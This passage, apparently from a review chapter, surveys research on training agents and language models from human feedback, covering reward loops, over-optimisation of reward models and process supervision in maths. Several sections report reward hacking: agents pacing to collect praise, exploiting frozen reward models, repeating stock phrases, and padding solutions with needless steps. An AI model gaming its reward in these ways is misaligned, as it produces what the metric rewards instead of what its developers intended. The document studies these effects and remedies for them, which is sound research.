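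The corridor from the discussion of shaping shows how praise can do this. It has states 0 to 4, reaching state 4 earns 1 and ends the attempt, and the discount factor is 0.9. Suppose a trainer adds 0.5 for every step towards the goal and nothing for a step back. An agent in state 1 that walks straight to the goal receives

0.5 + 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.81 × (0.5 + 1) = 2.17

An agent that paces between states 1 and 2 for ever receives 0.5 on every second step:

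0.5 + 0.81 × 0.5 + 0.81² × 0.5 + … = 0.5 / (1 − 0.81) = 2.63

Pacing is therefore worth more than finishing. Even in state 3, next to the goal, finishing is worth 1.5, while turning back and pacing between states 2 and 3 is worth 2.37. Although the trainer praised only correct steps, pacing lets the agent repeat a correct step and keep earning praise, which stops when it reaches the goal.

As with the circling bicycle, a trainer could avoid this problem by penalizing backward steps. Subtracting 0.5 for each one reduces the value of pacing to 0.26. A smaller reward for progress would also work, but it would have to be below about 0.27, a limit that depends on the discount factor and the reward for finishing. Few trainers would know either number. People who compare clips don't choose the size of the reward, because the reward model and the rescaling of its output determine it.

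The agent that drops the ball in Pong, much like the agent that steps back in the corridor, gives up a little now so that it can repeat something the labellers liked. Ibarz and colleagues found that recordings of expert play guided exploration more consistently than preference labels did. With preference labels alone, the agent made no progress in Montezuma's Revenge or Private Eye.

### How people use rewards to teach

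Psychologists and roboticists studied this problem before the Atari experiments. In *Reinforcement Learning with Human Teachers*, Thomaz, Hoffman and Breazeal asked 18 people to teach a simulated robot called Sophie to bake a cake. Sophie used Q-learning in a kitchen with about 10,000 possible states. At any moment, a trainer could send a reward between −1 and 1 by dragging the mouse, and click on an object to show what the reward was about.

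The instructions described these messages as feedback, but many people also used them to tell Sophie what to do next. For instance, when Sophie faced the shelf, 15 of the 18 people rewarded an empty bowl or tray that was still on it, which makes sense only as a hint to pick the object up. The algorithm could not interpret hints and credited the reward to what Sophie had just done.

About 70% of the rewards were positive. Most trainers gave more praise than punishment in the first quarter of the session, well before Sophie behaved correctly. Some said in interviews that they thought she would learn better from encouragement. This habit makes reward pits more likely, because an agent can keep collecting reward by repeating any loop in which praise outweighs punishment.

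Even so, 17 of the 18 people managed to teach Sophie the task. Her low discount factor of 0.75 may have helped, because it meant she gave little weight to distant rewards. With the same discount factor in the corridor, pacing would be worth 1.14 and finishing 1.72, so the trainer's praise would do no harm. In a companion paper, Thomaz and Breazeal (2006) let people guide the robot's next action as well as reward its last one. A second user study found significant improvements on several measures of learning.

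Ho, Littman and colleagues (2015), in *Teaching with Rewards and Punishments*, tested whether people treat rewards as incentives or as a way of telling the learner what is right. In their task, a virtual dog had to follow a path across a nine-tile grid, from one corner to a house in the opposite corner, and keep out of a garden. Thirty-nine people watched 24 single moves, each by a different dog, and responded to each move on a scale from a mild electric shock (−1) through scolding and praise to a few treats (+1).

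A dog in the grid can walk a six-move loop by following the path for three moves, then turning into the garden and returning to where it started. Four of the moves are right for the tile on which they begin, and two are wrong. On average, people's responses to the six moves added up to +1.20, so a dog that wanted as many treats as possible would keep repeating the loop.

Ho, Cushman and colleagues (2019) analysed these responses further in *People Teach With Rewards and Punishments as Communication, Not Reinforcements* and found that 36 of the 39 people had rewarded at least one loop. These people probably thought the dogs cared about the total, since 35 of the 39 said a dog would prefer two scoldings followed by four praises to no response at all. About two-fifths of them praised right moves and punished wrong ones. Another two-fifths rewarded any move onto the path, even one that led away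 from the house, which makes looping easier still.

People reduce their praise once a dog has learned the task, but slowly. In one experiment, 37 people trained a single dog for eight simulated days. The dog improved until it performed perfectly on days six and seven, then walked the loop on day eight. The rewards people gave for the loop still totaled +0.67 on average. In a longer version with seven perfect days, the average total fell to +0.19, which was not distinguishable from zero, although people still rewarded the correct steps along the way.

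The dogs in these experiments followed a script, so nobody saw a dog exploit the rewards they had given. Further experiments therefore used agents that learned, some by maximising reward and others by treating it as a sign of which actions were correct. Ho and colleagues report that people in all their experiments were strongly biased towards using rewards to communicate.

### The same step earns praise or blame

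How people respond to an action also depends on how well the learner has been doing. MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017) showed this in *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* with another virtual dog, which had to reach a yellow tile quickly without crossing green ones. They told each participant that the dog was already "bad", "alright" or "good" at the task, and it behaved accordingly in its first two attempts. In the third, the dog took the same route for every participant, which avoided the green tiles but was longer than necessary.

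The table gives the response to the first step of that third attempt, on a scale from −50 to 50.

| Earlier behaviour | Mean response | Median response |
|---|---|---|
| Bad (crossed the green tiles) | +9.8 | +24 |
| Alright (avoided them by a long route) | −18.3 | −23.5 |
| Good (avoided them by the shortest route) | −10.8 | −18 |

People praised the step when it was an improvement and punished it when it wasn't. No fixed reward can reproduce these responses, because the same step from the same tile would need both a positive and a negative value. A model fitted to ratings from a whole training session would mix the praise and the punishment.

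Trainers' responses resemble an advantage measured against the learner's current policy instead of the best one. Suppose three actions lead to returns of 0, 5 and 10. The middle action has an advantage of about +5 when the learner nearly always picks the worst action, and about −5 once it nearly always picks the best. The best action's advantage shrinks to zero as the learner adopts it, which fits how trainers gradually stop praising a learned habit.

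These results come from ratings of single actions. A person who compares two clips doesn't have to remember how the agent behaved an hour ago, so the shifting standard may matter less for the labels used in the Atari experiments. The tendency to prefer a correct step without considering what the praise will lead the agent to do could affect both ratings and comparisons.

### Reading feedback as an advantage

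Ibarz and colleagues cite this work for the view that people are bad at shaping rewards. MacGlashan and colleagues themselves put more of the blame on algorithms that misread what people mean. If praise is a comment on an action, an algorithm can use it to make that action more likely without adding up the praise that might follow. Their algorithm, Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans (COACH), does this with the following update:

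change in weights = α × f × ∇ log π(a | s)

Here f is the person's feedback on action a in state s, and α is the learning rate. The last factor is the direction of change in the network's weights that makes the action more probable, and negative feedback reverses it. If the feedback equals the action's advantage over the current policy, the average update raises the expected return, and the policy converges to a local optimum, which no small change would improve.

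With this update, the trainer's praise does no harm in the corridor. Each reward of 0.5 makes a step forward more likely, while a step back gets no reward and becomes no more likely. The agent ends up walking to the goal, even though the same rewards made another agent pace back and forth.

MacGlashan and colleagues tried COACH on a small wheeled robot that used camera images to choose a movement 30 times a second. A trainer with a game controller taught it five behaviours, such as following a ball or going back and forth between a ball and a cylinder, each in less than two minutes. They compared COACH with TAMER (Training an Agent Manually via Evaluative Reinforcement; Knox, Fasel and Stone, 2009, *Design Principles for Creating Human-Shapable Agents*), the method behind the Bowling agents. TAMER learned the three simpler behaviours but failed at the two that the trainer built up from parts.

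TAMER also avoids reward loops, since it never adds up future ratings. Its weakness is treating each rating as an estimate of a fixed quantity. In one test, the trainer gave the robot many quick rewards for staying still near the ball, and then a single reward when it stayed still again. The smaller reward lowered TAMER's estimate for staying still, and the robot drove off. With COACH, any positive reward for an action strengthens that action.

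The robot experiment is only a demonstration. The trainer was one of the paper's authors and knew which teaching strategies the algorithm was meant to support. The experiment had no true reward to train on, so it can't show whether human feedback through COACH would work better than a true reward.

COACH also depends on people giving the kind of feedback it was designed for. Shah, Halpern and colleagues (2021) show in *Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace* that COACH can settle on a poor policy if the trainer instead reports each step's immediate reward, because the original algorithm ignores the discount factor. They propose a variant, E-COACH, and prove that it converges when the feedback consists of immediate rewards, advantages, or a 1 for a right action and a 0 for a wrong one.

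E-COACH achieves this by crediting each piece of feedback to every earlier action in the attempt. In effect, it adds up future feedback again, which can bring back the loops. The proof for right-or-wrong feedback assumes that an agent following the trainer's intended policy earns 1 at every step forever. In the corridor, that agent would earn 10 in total from state 1 if the trainer kept rewarding it after it reached the goal, while pacing would earn only 5.26. If the rewards stop at the goal, walking straight there earns 2.71, less than pacing. An algorithm that handles more kinds of feedback may therefore need more care about how attempts end.

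### Human feedback on top of the true reward

When a reward is available, an agent can learn from both the reward and a person. Zhang, Torabi and colleagues (2021), in *Recent Advances in Leveraging Human Guidance for Sequential Decision-Making Tasks*, note that human guidance can greatly shorten learning even then. MacGlashan and colleagues list several attempts to combine the two, including Knox and Stone's 2010 method, later known as TAMER+RL. An agent that uses both can keep learning after the trainer leaves, but somebody still has to program the reward.

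In *Policy Shaping With Human Teachers*, Cederborg, Grover and colleagues (2015) combined human feedback with the game's reward on two small Pac-Man boards. Twenty-six volunteers watched videos of the game and pressed one button for a correct action and another for a bad one. The agent then learned from the game's reward by Q-learning, and the volunteers' feedback influenced only which actions it tried.

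The method assumes that each verdict is right with probability C, which the researchers set to 0.7. If an action has received Δ more positive verdicts than negative ones, the estimated probability that it is good is

C^Δ / (C^Δ + (1 − C)^Δ)

One positive verdict gives 70% and three give 93%, while an action with no verdicts stays at 50%. The agent multiplies each action's percentage by the probability Q-learning gives that action, then rescales the results to add up to 1. If Q-learning gives two actions equal probability and only one of them has a verdict, a single positive one, the agent chooses that action 58% of the time.

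The researchers compared the volunteers with an oracle that judged the same moves, and with an agent that had no teacher. The table gives the average score over 1,000 games of learning.

| Teacher | First board | Second board |
|---|---|---|
| None (true reward only) | 426 | 354 |
| Oracle | 444 | 372 |
| Volunteers | 462 | 413 |

Compared with training on the true reward alone, the volunteers' verdicts improved performance twice as much as the oracle's on the first board and about three times as much on the second. Cederborg and colleagues had predicted that the oracle would do better. It did worse because it compared each action with a single winning policy and rejected any that differed, even if the action was part of another way to win. The volunteers accepted several good strategies. An oracle with access to the value of every action would not have made this mistake, so the result is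 weak evidence that people judge better than a program with full access to the score.

The result is better evidence that people can add something useful to the true reward. The volunteers helped the agent learn faster, though Q-learning eventually finds the best policy on these boards with or without a teacher. Their judgement didn't limit how good the policy could become, because the agent still learned from the true reward.

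The instructions also affected the scores. The volunteers gave no verdict about 30% of the time. When the researchers told them that the agent would take silence as approval, the average scores fell to 447 and 371, about the same as the oracle's. When the researchers said that silence would count as disapproval, the averages were 459 and 410, almost as high as with no instruction about silence.

### Training the labellers

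Researchers can try to change how people judge instead of changing the algorithm to suit them. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues found that changing the wording of the question produced only small shifts, but they also tried stronger measures in the delivery-van game. They showed some labellers the partial return of each clip (the points it earned) and others its regret (how far it fell short of the best possible play). In both groups, choices moved towards the displayed number. Reward models that assumed the matching rule then led to near-optimal driving more often when fitted to these choices than when fitted to those of labellers who had seen neither number. This isn't a practical remedy, because computing either number requires the true reward.

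Teaching people to work out the numbers themselves is more realistic, but it had mixed results. The table compares ten trained labellers with ten untrained ones in each case.

| Taught to judge by | Labelled | Choices closer to the rule? | Near-optimal behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regret | The same game | Yes | More often |
| Partial return | The same game | Yes | Less often |
| Regret | A new game | No clear change | More often |
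| Partial return | A new game | Yes | More often |

In the second row, labellers were taught to judge a clip by the points it earned, as the usual oracle does. They followed the rule better, but the learned reward got worse, which is a reason not to teach people to imitate that oracle. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues attribute the result to labels based on partial return, which can leave the reward underdetermined. In the new game, people taught to judge by regret reported more trouble concentrating, and the team suspects that calculating it had tired them. The team suggests teaching people to estimate regret by intuition, since untrained people already tend to judge that way.

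These comparisons were all between trained and untrained people, so they don't show whether training would let human labels beat synthetic ones or the true reward. On Ant, a short instruction to look first for an upright robot was apparently enough for human labels to beat the synthetic ones. A similar instruction to put points above hits might have helped in Pong and Breakout, but Ibarz and colleagues don't report trying one.

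## Whether the gain lasts as training continues

A learned reward can speed up an agent's early progress but mislead it later. In Razin and colleagues' experiment with Pythia, models trained on learned rewards at first scored higher on the true reward than models trained on it directly, but their scores then levelled off and sometimes fell.

As in Karpathy's thought experiment about Go, training soon leads the agent to behaviour that nobody has labelled, where the reward model's scores are partly guesswork. The agent misses opportunities that the model underrates and is drawn to behaviour that the model overrates. Suppose the agent can choose among 1,000 unfamiliar kinds of behaviour that are all equally good, and the model's errors on them average zero, with a standard deviation of 1 point. The model will typically overrate the highest-scoring one by about 3.2 points, and the agent will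 choose it. A model that is right on average can therefore be badly wrong about the behaviour that training produces.

According to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review, a reward model has to be reliable on the outputs the policy will produce as it is optimised. Researchers use the term over-optimisation when further training raises the reward model's score but lowers the true reward.

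### Early labels and frozen reward models

When Christiano and colleagues collected all the synthetic labels at the beginning of training, 700 for each robot task and 5,500 for each Atari game, the agents did poorly. In Pong, some learned to avoid losing points but not to win them, which led to extremely long rallies that repeated the same sequence of shots. They explain that a reward model fitted to early clips captures only part of the true reward. An untrained Pong player loses nearly every point, so the clips probably showed many lost points and hardly any winning shots.

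Ibarz and colleagues also trained new agents from scratch on frozen reward models. For each game, they used the final reward model from their best run, which had received labels throughout that run. The new agents had a fully trained reward model from the first step, but they did not do significantly better than the original agents in any of the nine games. In Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, they did much worse. The predicted reward rose dramatically in these games while the score collapsed, because the agents had found loopholes in the reward model.

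The researchers attribute some loopholes to rewards that come at the wrong moment. Their reward models generally matched the game's score better over 1,000 steps than over 25, and an agent can exploit a mistimed reward, for instance by repeatedly approaching an object without picking it up.

### A good reward or a good training history

An agent can therefore do well even if its final reward model would fail to train another agent. McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023) studied this in *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, using HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot. They trained an agent and a reward model together, with 2,000 synthetic comparisons collected over 50 rounds, then froze the reward model and trained new agents on it with the same algorithm.

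McKinney and colleagues varied how much the original agent practised between rounds, from a total of 1 million steps to 8 million, but kept the number of labels the same. For each amount of practice, they trained 10 original agents and 50 new ones. More practice made the original agents better but the new agents worse. With 8 million steps, most of the labelled clips showed a robot that already ran well. The researchers suspect that the reward model had too few examples of the transition from bad running to good, so its rewards were a poor guide for a beginner.

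In a second experiment, an agent in a grid of 20 by 20 cells earned reward for staying in the inner of two rooms. The original agents mostly stayed there, so the labels contained little information about the outer room, and some reward models mistakenly gave parts of it a very high reward. Some of the new agents ended up with almost no true reward. When the reward was averaged over five models, which tended to make mistakes in different places, every new agent did at least as well as the original one. The original agents did about equally well with one model or five, so their scores did not reveal the fault. Both tasks were simple, and in another small grid world extra practice did not harm the new agents.

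These results complicate the claim that people shape rewards better than programmers do. An agent trained with continuing feedback learns from a series of reward models, each of which needs to be accurate only for the agent's current behavior. If the final model can't train a new agent from scratch, the success came from the whole series, which worked more like a curriculum than a better reward function. Christiano and colleagues don't report testing the final models on new agents for Ant or Enduro, the two tasks on which human labels did best.

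### How far a policy can safely move

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) contains the best-known measurements of over-optimisation. Having human judges rate thousands of answers would have cost too much, so the researchers treated the scores of a reward model with 6 billion parameters as the answers' true quality. They used this "gold" model to label 100,000 pairs of answers by which was better. They then trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on most of these labels, used them to improve a language model, and scored the results with the gold model.

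They improved the answers in two ways. One was reinforcement learning. The other, best-of-n sampling, leaves the policy as it is, generates n answers to each prompt and keeps the one that the small reward model scores highest. In both cases they measured how far the resulting answers had moved from the starting policy by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

KL = average of log(new probability of an answer / starting probability)

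The average is over answers from the new policy. A divergence of 10 means that these answers are typically about 22,000 times as probable as they were under the starting policy. With d for the square root of the KL divergence, and α and β for constants fitted to the data, the gain in gold reward followed two curves:

best-of-n: gain = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: gain = d(α − β log d)

Both curves rise and then fall. The best-of-n curve peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to zero at twice that distance. The reinforcement learning curve peaks at d = exp(α/β − 1) and returns to zero at about 2.7 times that distance, where the policy is no better than before training. The best-of-n formula, chosen using data for up to 1,000 answers per prompt, then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000.

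Larger reward models had a smaller β, which postpones the decline. With α fixed at 1, for instance, lowering β from 0.5 to 0.4 moves the peak for reinforcement learning from d = 2.7 to d = 4.5 and raises the best gain from 1.36 to 1.79. More labels led to higher gold scores and less over-optimisation, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size were hardly better than chance. Policy size mattered less, and policies with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters peaked at almost the same distance.

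Gao and colleagues distinguish two kinds of error. If the reward model's score is the true reward plus independent random noise of equal variance, then on average half of any increase in the score is an increase in the true reward. Under the assumptions they analyse, this noise slows progress but can't reverse it. A decline in the true reward requires errors that grow as the policy's outputs become less like the reward model's training data. For example, if longer answers were always better in the labelled data, the reward model may keep rewarding length well after it has stopped helping.

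### What later work has changed

The 2022 measurements used models from the GPT-3 era and one batch of labels. Overoptimization also occurs in methods that train a policy directly on preferences, without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) fitted the same reinforcement-learning curve to these methods, using GPT-4's judgments in place of the gold reward.

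Gao and colleagues had found no clean formula for the effect of more labels. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. If M is the number of comparisons and K the KL divergence that the developer allows, the best attainable gain grows roughly as

√min(log M, K)

The smaller of the two quantities sets the limit, so extra movement brings no further gain when labels are few, nor do extra labels when little movement is allowed. Labels also have steeply diminishing returns. Going from a thousand comparisons to a million doubles log M, which raises the limit by only about 41%, ignoring constants. The formula describes the best that any method could do, so the limit levels off instead of falling.

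Aouad and colleagues tested the effect of labels using a 70-billion-parameter gold model and 600 to 300,000 comparisons. The formula fitted the peak gains closely, although a plain logarithm fitted almost as well for the smallest reward model. They selected or reweighted answers from a fixed policy, and left tests with human labels and actual policy training to future work.

Current models still show the decline. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026) trained a 35-billion-parameter model for clinical counselling and, separately, for story writing. The reward model for counselling was based on psychologists' judgements, and the one for writing was based on readers' preferences. The scores from both reward models kept rising over 200 training steps, but the policy's scores on outside benchmarks peaked and then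 fell. By the end of training, the counselling score had dropped from 3.69 to 3.37 and the writing score from 58.9 to 54.8.

The faults were easy to spot. About 60% of the counsellor's replies eventually began with "Okay", and almost every story contained the word "galactic", whatever the prompt. A psychologist comparing two replies would have no reason to reject one for beginning with "Okay". The reward model scored one reply at a time, so its scores could not reflect how often the policy repeated that opening. When Baldo and colleagues included earlier replies from the same conversation in the reward model's input, the benchmark score still rose and then fell.

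### Fresh labels during training

The usual remedy is to keep labelling, so that people can mark down an exploit once it appears. Ibarz and colleagues found lasting reward hacking only with frozen reward models. When labelling continued, the score sometimes dropped while the predicted reward rose, but the score then recovered. Intermittent labelling was enough. The contractors labelled clips about every six hours, on a schedule with fewer labels as training went on.

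Gao and colleagues used their formula to predict how much language models would benefit from refitting the reward model during training. If a developer splits the total distance d into k equal stages and fits a new reward model before each, the predicted gain rises by βd log k. Four stages would make the best attainable gain four times as large. The prediction assumes that α and β stay the same at every stage, and the researchers expected it to fail beyond some number of stages.

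Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, ran four rounds of labelling and training with small language models and a gold model as judge. Over-optimisation shrank with each round but never disappeared, and for most methods the gains diminished after the third round. In the first round, policies that moved very far from the original policy had negative gold scores. By the fourth, the methods that restarted from the original policy each round kept positive scores at similar distances.

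The most reliable method was also wasteful, because each round it reset the policy to its starting point and fitted a new reward model to all the labels collected so far, which took more computation every time. Continuing from the previous policy is closer to what Gao and colleagues assumed, but it worked badly. A policy that had over-optimised was hard to repair, and in the third and fourth rounds its average gold score never rose above zero. Wolf and colleagues therefore stress early stopping for any method that doesn't restart.

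Updating both models after every small batch of labels avoids the restarts. In *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026) did this with a 9-billion-parameter language model and simulated human choices. With fewer than 20,000 labels, their method matched one that used 200,000 labels collected in advance. It also chose which answers to compare based on the reward model's estimated uncertainty, so fresh labels alone don't account for the tenfold reduction in labels.

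Earlier online methods collapsed after enough training, even though their labels were fresh. Asghari and colleagues prevented the collapse by adding a small positive constant to every reinforcement signal. This changed how the policy learned but not what the labels contained, so outdated labels can't be the only cause of late failures.

Continuous labelling needs people, or a substitute for them, throughout training. *General Exploratory Bonus for Optimistic Exploration in RLHF* (2025) notes that developers have used repeated rounds of labelling for Claude and Meta's Llama models, but that the usual way of choosing answers to label is inefficient. According to *Towards Efficient Online Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (2025), most implementations still collect preferences only once.

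Repairing a reward model once may not be enough. Baldo and colleagues expanded the original set of about 30,000 comparisons with about 15,000 more that penalised the faults found in their counselling model. The new reward model was about as accurate as the old one on test data, and a policy trained on it again improved and then declined, mostly because of different faults. The researchers generated the added comparisons from the list of faults and the old reward model's scores, which was a weaker remedy than collecting new human judgements.

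Updating the penalties during training worked better. Every five steps, a language model read 32 recent answers and looked for new habits that seemed to raise the reward model's scores. A second model checked every training answer against the current list and subtracted half a point for each habit it found. The counselling score fell from a peak of 3.92 to 3.80 and the writing score from 62.1 to 60.5, but both ended above the best scores achieved with the reward model alone. The method requires an extra judgement for every answer, and it can't penalise a habit until the policy has developed it.

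### Limits on drift and early stopping

A developer can also keep the policy from going far enough to reach the worst errors, commonly by penalizing it for drifting from the starting model. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, this penalty worked much like early stopping. It made the policy settle sooner, but at any given distance from the starting model, the gold reward was no higher than without the penalty. They caution that this result may depend on their training settings.

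Aouad and colleagues suggest a limit that grows with the logarithm of the number of labels. For 300,000 comparisons, that logarithm is about 12.6, and the suggested limit is lower if only some of the labels are relevant to a given prompt. A tighter limit wastes information in the labels, while a looser one risks over-optimisation. The number doesn't carry over directly to reinforcement learning, which Gao and colleagues found uses far more KL divergence than best-of-n sampling for the same improvement. A tight limit may also cause trouble later, since *Pessimism's Paradox*, a 2026 study of reasoning models, links cautious training on fixed data to more reward hacking once online training begins.

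Early stopping requires fewer resources. In the counselling experiment, keeping the best version instead of the last would have given a score of 3.69 instead of 3.37. But stopping early gives up whatever further training could have achieved. Asghari and colleagues found that going back to a version from before the collapse, or lowering the learning rate to delay it, gave worse results than their modified method.

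To know when to stop training, a developer needs a measure of quality other than the reward model's score, which is still rising when quality begins to decline. In an Atari game, the points are a readily available measure, but an agent could also train on them directly, and then its training reward would not diverge from the game score. For counselling or stories, each check requires new human judgements or a benchmark that can itself be wrong.

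## Language-model tasks whose answers can be checked

Mathematics problems, programming exercises and multiple-choice questions allow a direct comparison between human labels and the true reward, because a program can check the result and a person can judge the same answer by reading it. Counselling and storytelling don't, because no program can compute a true reward for them. Judging a long solution is harder than judging the driving-game clips in the 2017 experiments, because anyone can see one car pass another but even a careful reader can miss a mistake in the solution.

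An outcome reward depends only on the final result, such as whether the answer is right or the program passes its tests. With process feedback, labellers judge the intermediate steps, so they can approve a good first step even if the solution later goes wrong. This resembles the early rewards that helped on Enduro.

### Labelled steps in word problems

In *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022) compared the two signals on GSM8K, a collection of grade-school math problems whose answers are all whole numbers. They trained a 70-billion-parameter language model and measured its final-answer error and its reasoning error. The final-answer error is the share of problems the model answered incorrectly. The reasoning error is the share of correctly answered problems for which human annotators found at least one wrong step in the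 model's solution.

The process feedback consisted of solutions written by people, which some models learned to imitate, and labels for individual steps. Annotators read 1,560 solutions by a model and marked the first major mistake in each, which gave 9,856 step labels. The researchers used these labels to fit a process-supervised reward model, which estimates after each step whether everything so far is correct. They also used synthetic labels, derived from the answer key, to fit an outcome-supervised reward model, which estimates after each step whether the final answer will be right.

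To train a policy, the researchers had it write 96 solutions to each problem, selected some of them and trained it to imitate those. With the outcome reward, they selected from the solutions with the right answer. With the outcome-supervised reward model, they took the solution with the highest score. With the process-supervised reward model, they had the policy write 96 versions of each step and continue from the highest-scoring one.

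| Starting point | Signal used in training | Final-answer error | Reasoning error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five worked examples | Right answers | 16.6% | 12.4% |
| Five worked examples | Outcome-supervised reward model | 13.8% | 5.5% |
| Human-written solutions | Right answers | 14.2% | 3.7% |
| Human-written solutions | Outcome-supervised reward model | 12.7% | 3.4% |
| Human-written solutions | Process-supervised reward model | 12.9% | 3.8% |

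In each of these tests, the policy again wrote 96 solutions and a reward model helped choose among them. Without the reward model, a policy trained only on right answers had a final-answer error of 23.5%, compared with 22.3% for one trained to imitate human-written solutions. Uesato and colleagues conclude that the two kinds of feedback lead to similar final-answer errors, although the outcome reward needs much less human work. The reasoning error was 19.8% for the first policy and 11.4% for the second, so learning from human solutions improved the reasoning more than the final answers.

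In the last two rows of the table, which compare the judges more directly, human step labels did no better on either measure than labels computed from the answer key. However, there were few human labels, and the researchers had to start the process-supervised reward model from the outcome-supervised one.

The first two rows resemble the surprising robot result of 2017. A reward model fitted to right and wrong answers trained a better policy than the right and wrong answers themselves, with no human step labels. Uesato and colleagues found that the reward model's predictions agreed more closely with people's step labels than with the outcome labels it had learned from, possibly because a network can recognise a faulty step more easily than it can solve the problem and compare the answers. But the policies also differed in what they imitated, which makes the comparison less certain. The first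 imitated every solution with a right answer, while the second imitated only the best-scoring one. The reasoning error rates are also uncertain, because they come from 200 problems per model, and the figure of 3.4% could be anything from 0% to 6.8% depending on whether both annotators or only one had to find a mistake.

### Choosing among sampled solutions

A year later, human step labels did much better. *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023) used a stronger model based on GPT-4, the harder MATH dataset, and about 80 times as many labels as the earlier study. People marked 800,000 steps in 75,000 solutions as positive, negative or neutral. Neutral steps were ambiguous, such as a valid step that was a poor idea.

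The researchers deliberately used the labels only up to the first mistake. Process feedback on a correct solution therefore contains the same information as a verdict that the whole solution is correct. When a solution is wrong, outcome feedback shows only that it contains a mistake, while process feedback also shows where the first one is.

The process-supervised reward model estimates the probability that each step is correct, and the product of these probabilities is the solution's score. Five steps at 95% each give a score of 77%, but if one of them drops to 20%, the score falls to 16%. The researchers sampled up to 1,860 solutions per problem from a fixed model, kept the one with the highest score and checked its final answer. The solutions chosen by the process-supervised model were correct on 78.2% of 500 test problems. It clearly outperformed both an outcome-supervised reward model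 and a majority vote among the sampled answers, and its lead grew as more solutions were sampled. On more than 200 questions from recent mathematics, physics and chemistry examinations, its choices were correct 72.9% of the time, compared with 63.8% for the outcome-supervised model and 61.3% for the majority vote.

These two reward models were trained on very different data. The outcome-supervised model had over ten times as many solutions, while the process-supervised model had mostly seen convincing wrong solutions, which the researchers selected because they expected labels on them to be the most informative. To compare the signals fairly, Lightman and colleagues used their large process-supervised model instead of people to label identical sets of solutions for smaller reward models, both step by step and as a whole. A third set of labels came from checking the final answers.

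Step labels worked best at every amount of data. The judge's verdicts on whole solutions came second and the answer key third. The same judge supplied the step labels and the verdicts, so the gap between them shows the benefit of a more detailed signal. The gap between the verdicts and the answer key depends on the judge, because the key counts a solution as correct even if it reaches the right answer through faulty reasoning. The experiment therefore supports the view that the form of the signal matters and that human knowledge does too, although that knowledge reached the smaller models only through another network.

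Lightman and colleagues provide the best evidence for human judgement on tasks with checkable answers, but they tested their reward model only on selecting among a policy's solutions. They did not train the policy with reinforcement learning, which they say was deliberate. A reward model that selects well from an unchanged policy's solutions may be a poor reward for a policy that can learn to exploit it.

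### Training on the step scores

In *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning*, Jiaxuan Gao, Xu and colleagues (2024) trained models with 1.5 billion and 7 billion parameters on mathematics. The baseline received a success reward, which depended only on whether the final answer was correct. Other models received the same reward plus scores from an outcome-supervised or process-supervised reward model. These reward models were good at choosing among finished solutions, but adding their scores to the success reward often brought no benefit, and some of the resulting policies were worse than the baseline.

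The policies had increased their reward by repeating correct but unnecessary steps. Suppose each correct step earns 0.95 and a right answer earns 1. A five-step solution then earns 5.75, and ten extra steps that restate something true raise this to 15.25, adding far more than the answer itself does. Lightman and colleagues' scoring rule would have discouraged such padding because it multiplies the step scores, so the ten extra steps would lower the solution's score from 77% to 46%. Reinforcement learning normally adds rewards, so it can encourage padding even when each step is judged sensibly.

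This is a version of the reward pits in Atari, where agents repeated whatever the labellers had praised. The remedies are similar too. Jiaxuan Gao and colleagues either capped the rewards for steps or rewarded the difference between neighbouring steps' scores, so that padding could not increase the total without limit. With these changes, the learned rewards improved even a 7-billion-parameter model that was already among the best of its size.

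Two other weaknesses have limited the use of step judges. *Step-Wise Formal Verification for LLM-Based Mathematical Problem Solving* (2025) reports earlier findings that process reward models typically fail on problems harder than those in GSM8K and MATH, and do worse than a general language model told to criticise each step. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) argues that a learned judge of steps is as open to gaming as a learned judge of whole answers, so adding one brings back a problem that checking the outcome had removed. It proposes checking steps by program instead. Each building block of a solution has a declared input and output type, and the program checks that the step conforms. This is more reliable where it applies, but a step can have the right type and still be a poor choice.

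### Rewarding progress without a person

Human labels for individual steps are expensive, so researchers have looked for ways to compute them. *LeanPRM* (2026) lists several. Math-Shepherd has a model continue from a step many times and counts how often it reaches the right answer. OmegaPRM does the same on a larger scale with a tree search, and RL Tango trains a step judge directly on outcomes. *LeanPRM* gets its labels from the Lean proof checker, then uses them to train a judge for proofs written in ordinary language.

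Counting successful continuations gives the value of a position. Rewarding that value directly would invite padding, just as it would invite pacing in the corridor. Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Rewarding Progress*, instead reward the change in value. Write V(s) for the chance of eventually reaching the right answer from a partial solution s. A step that turns s into s′ earns

progress = V(s′) − V(s)

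and for the last step, V(s′) is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The table follows an invented solution that starts with a 30% chance of success.

| Step | Chance of success afterwards | Progress |
|---|---|---|
| Sets up the right equation | 60% | +0.30 |
| Restates the equation | 60% | 0 |
| Makes a sign error | 5% | −0.55 |
| Notices and corrects the error | 60% | +0.55 |
| Gives the right answer | 100% | +0.40 |

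Restating the equation adds no reward. Making an error and then correcting it also adds no net reward, so the model can't raise its total by repeating the cycle. The total is 0.70, the final outcome of 1 minus the starting chance of 0.30, and every other successful solution to the problem has the same total. This is the potential-based bonus of the 1999 theorem, with the chance of success as the potential and no discounting. Computing it requires only an answer key and many attempts.

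The chance of success after a step depends on which policy continues from it. Setlur and colleagues call this policy the prover and argue that it should differ from the policy being trained. If the policy being trained is its own prover, the measured progress is its advantage, which ordinary reinforcement learning already tries to estimate, so adding it contributes nothing new. A prover can't distinguish good steps from bad ones if it always succeeds, even after a bad step, or always fails.

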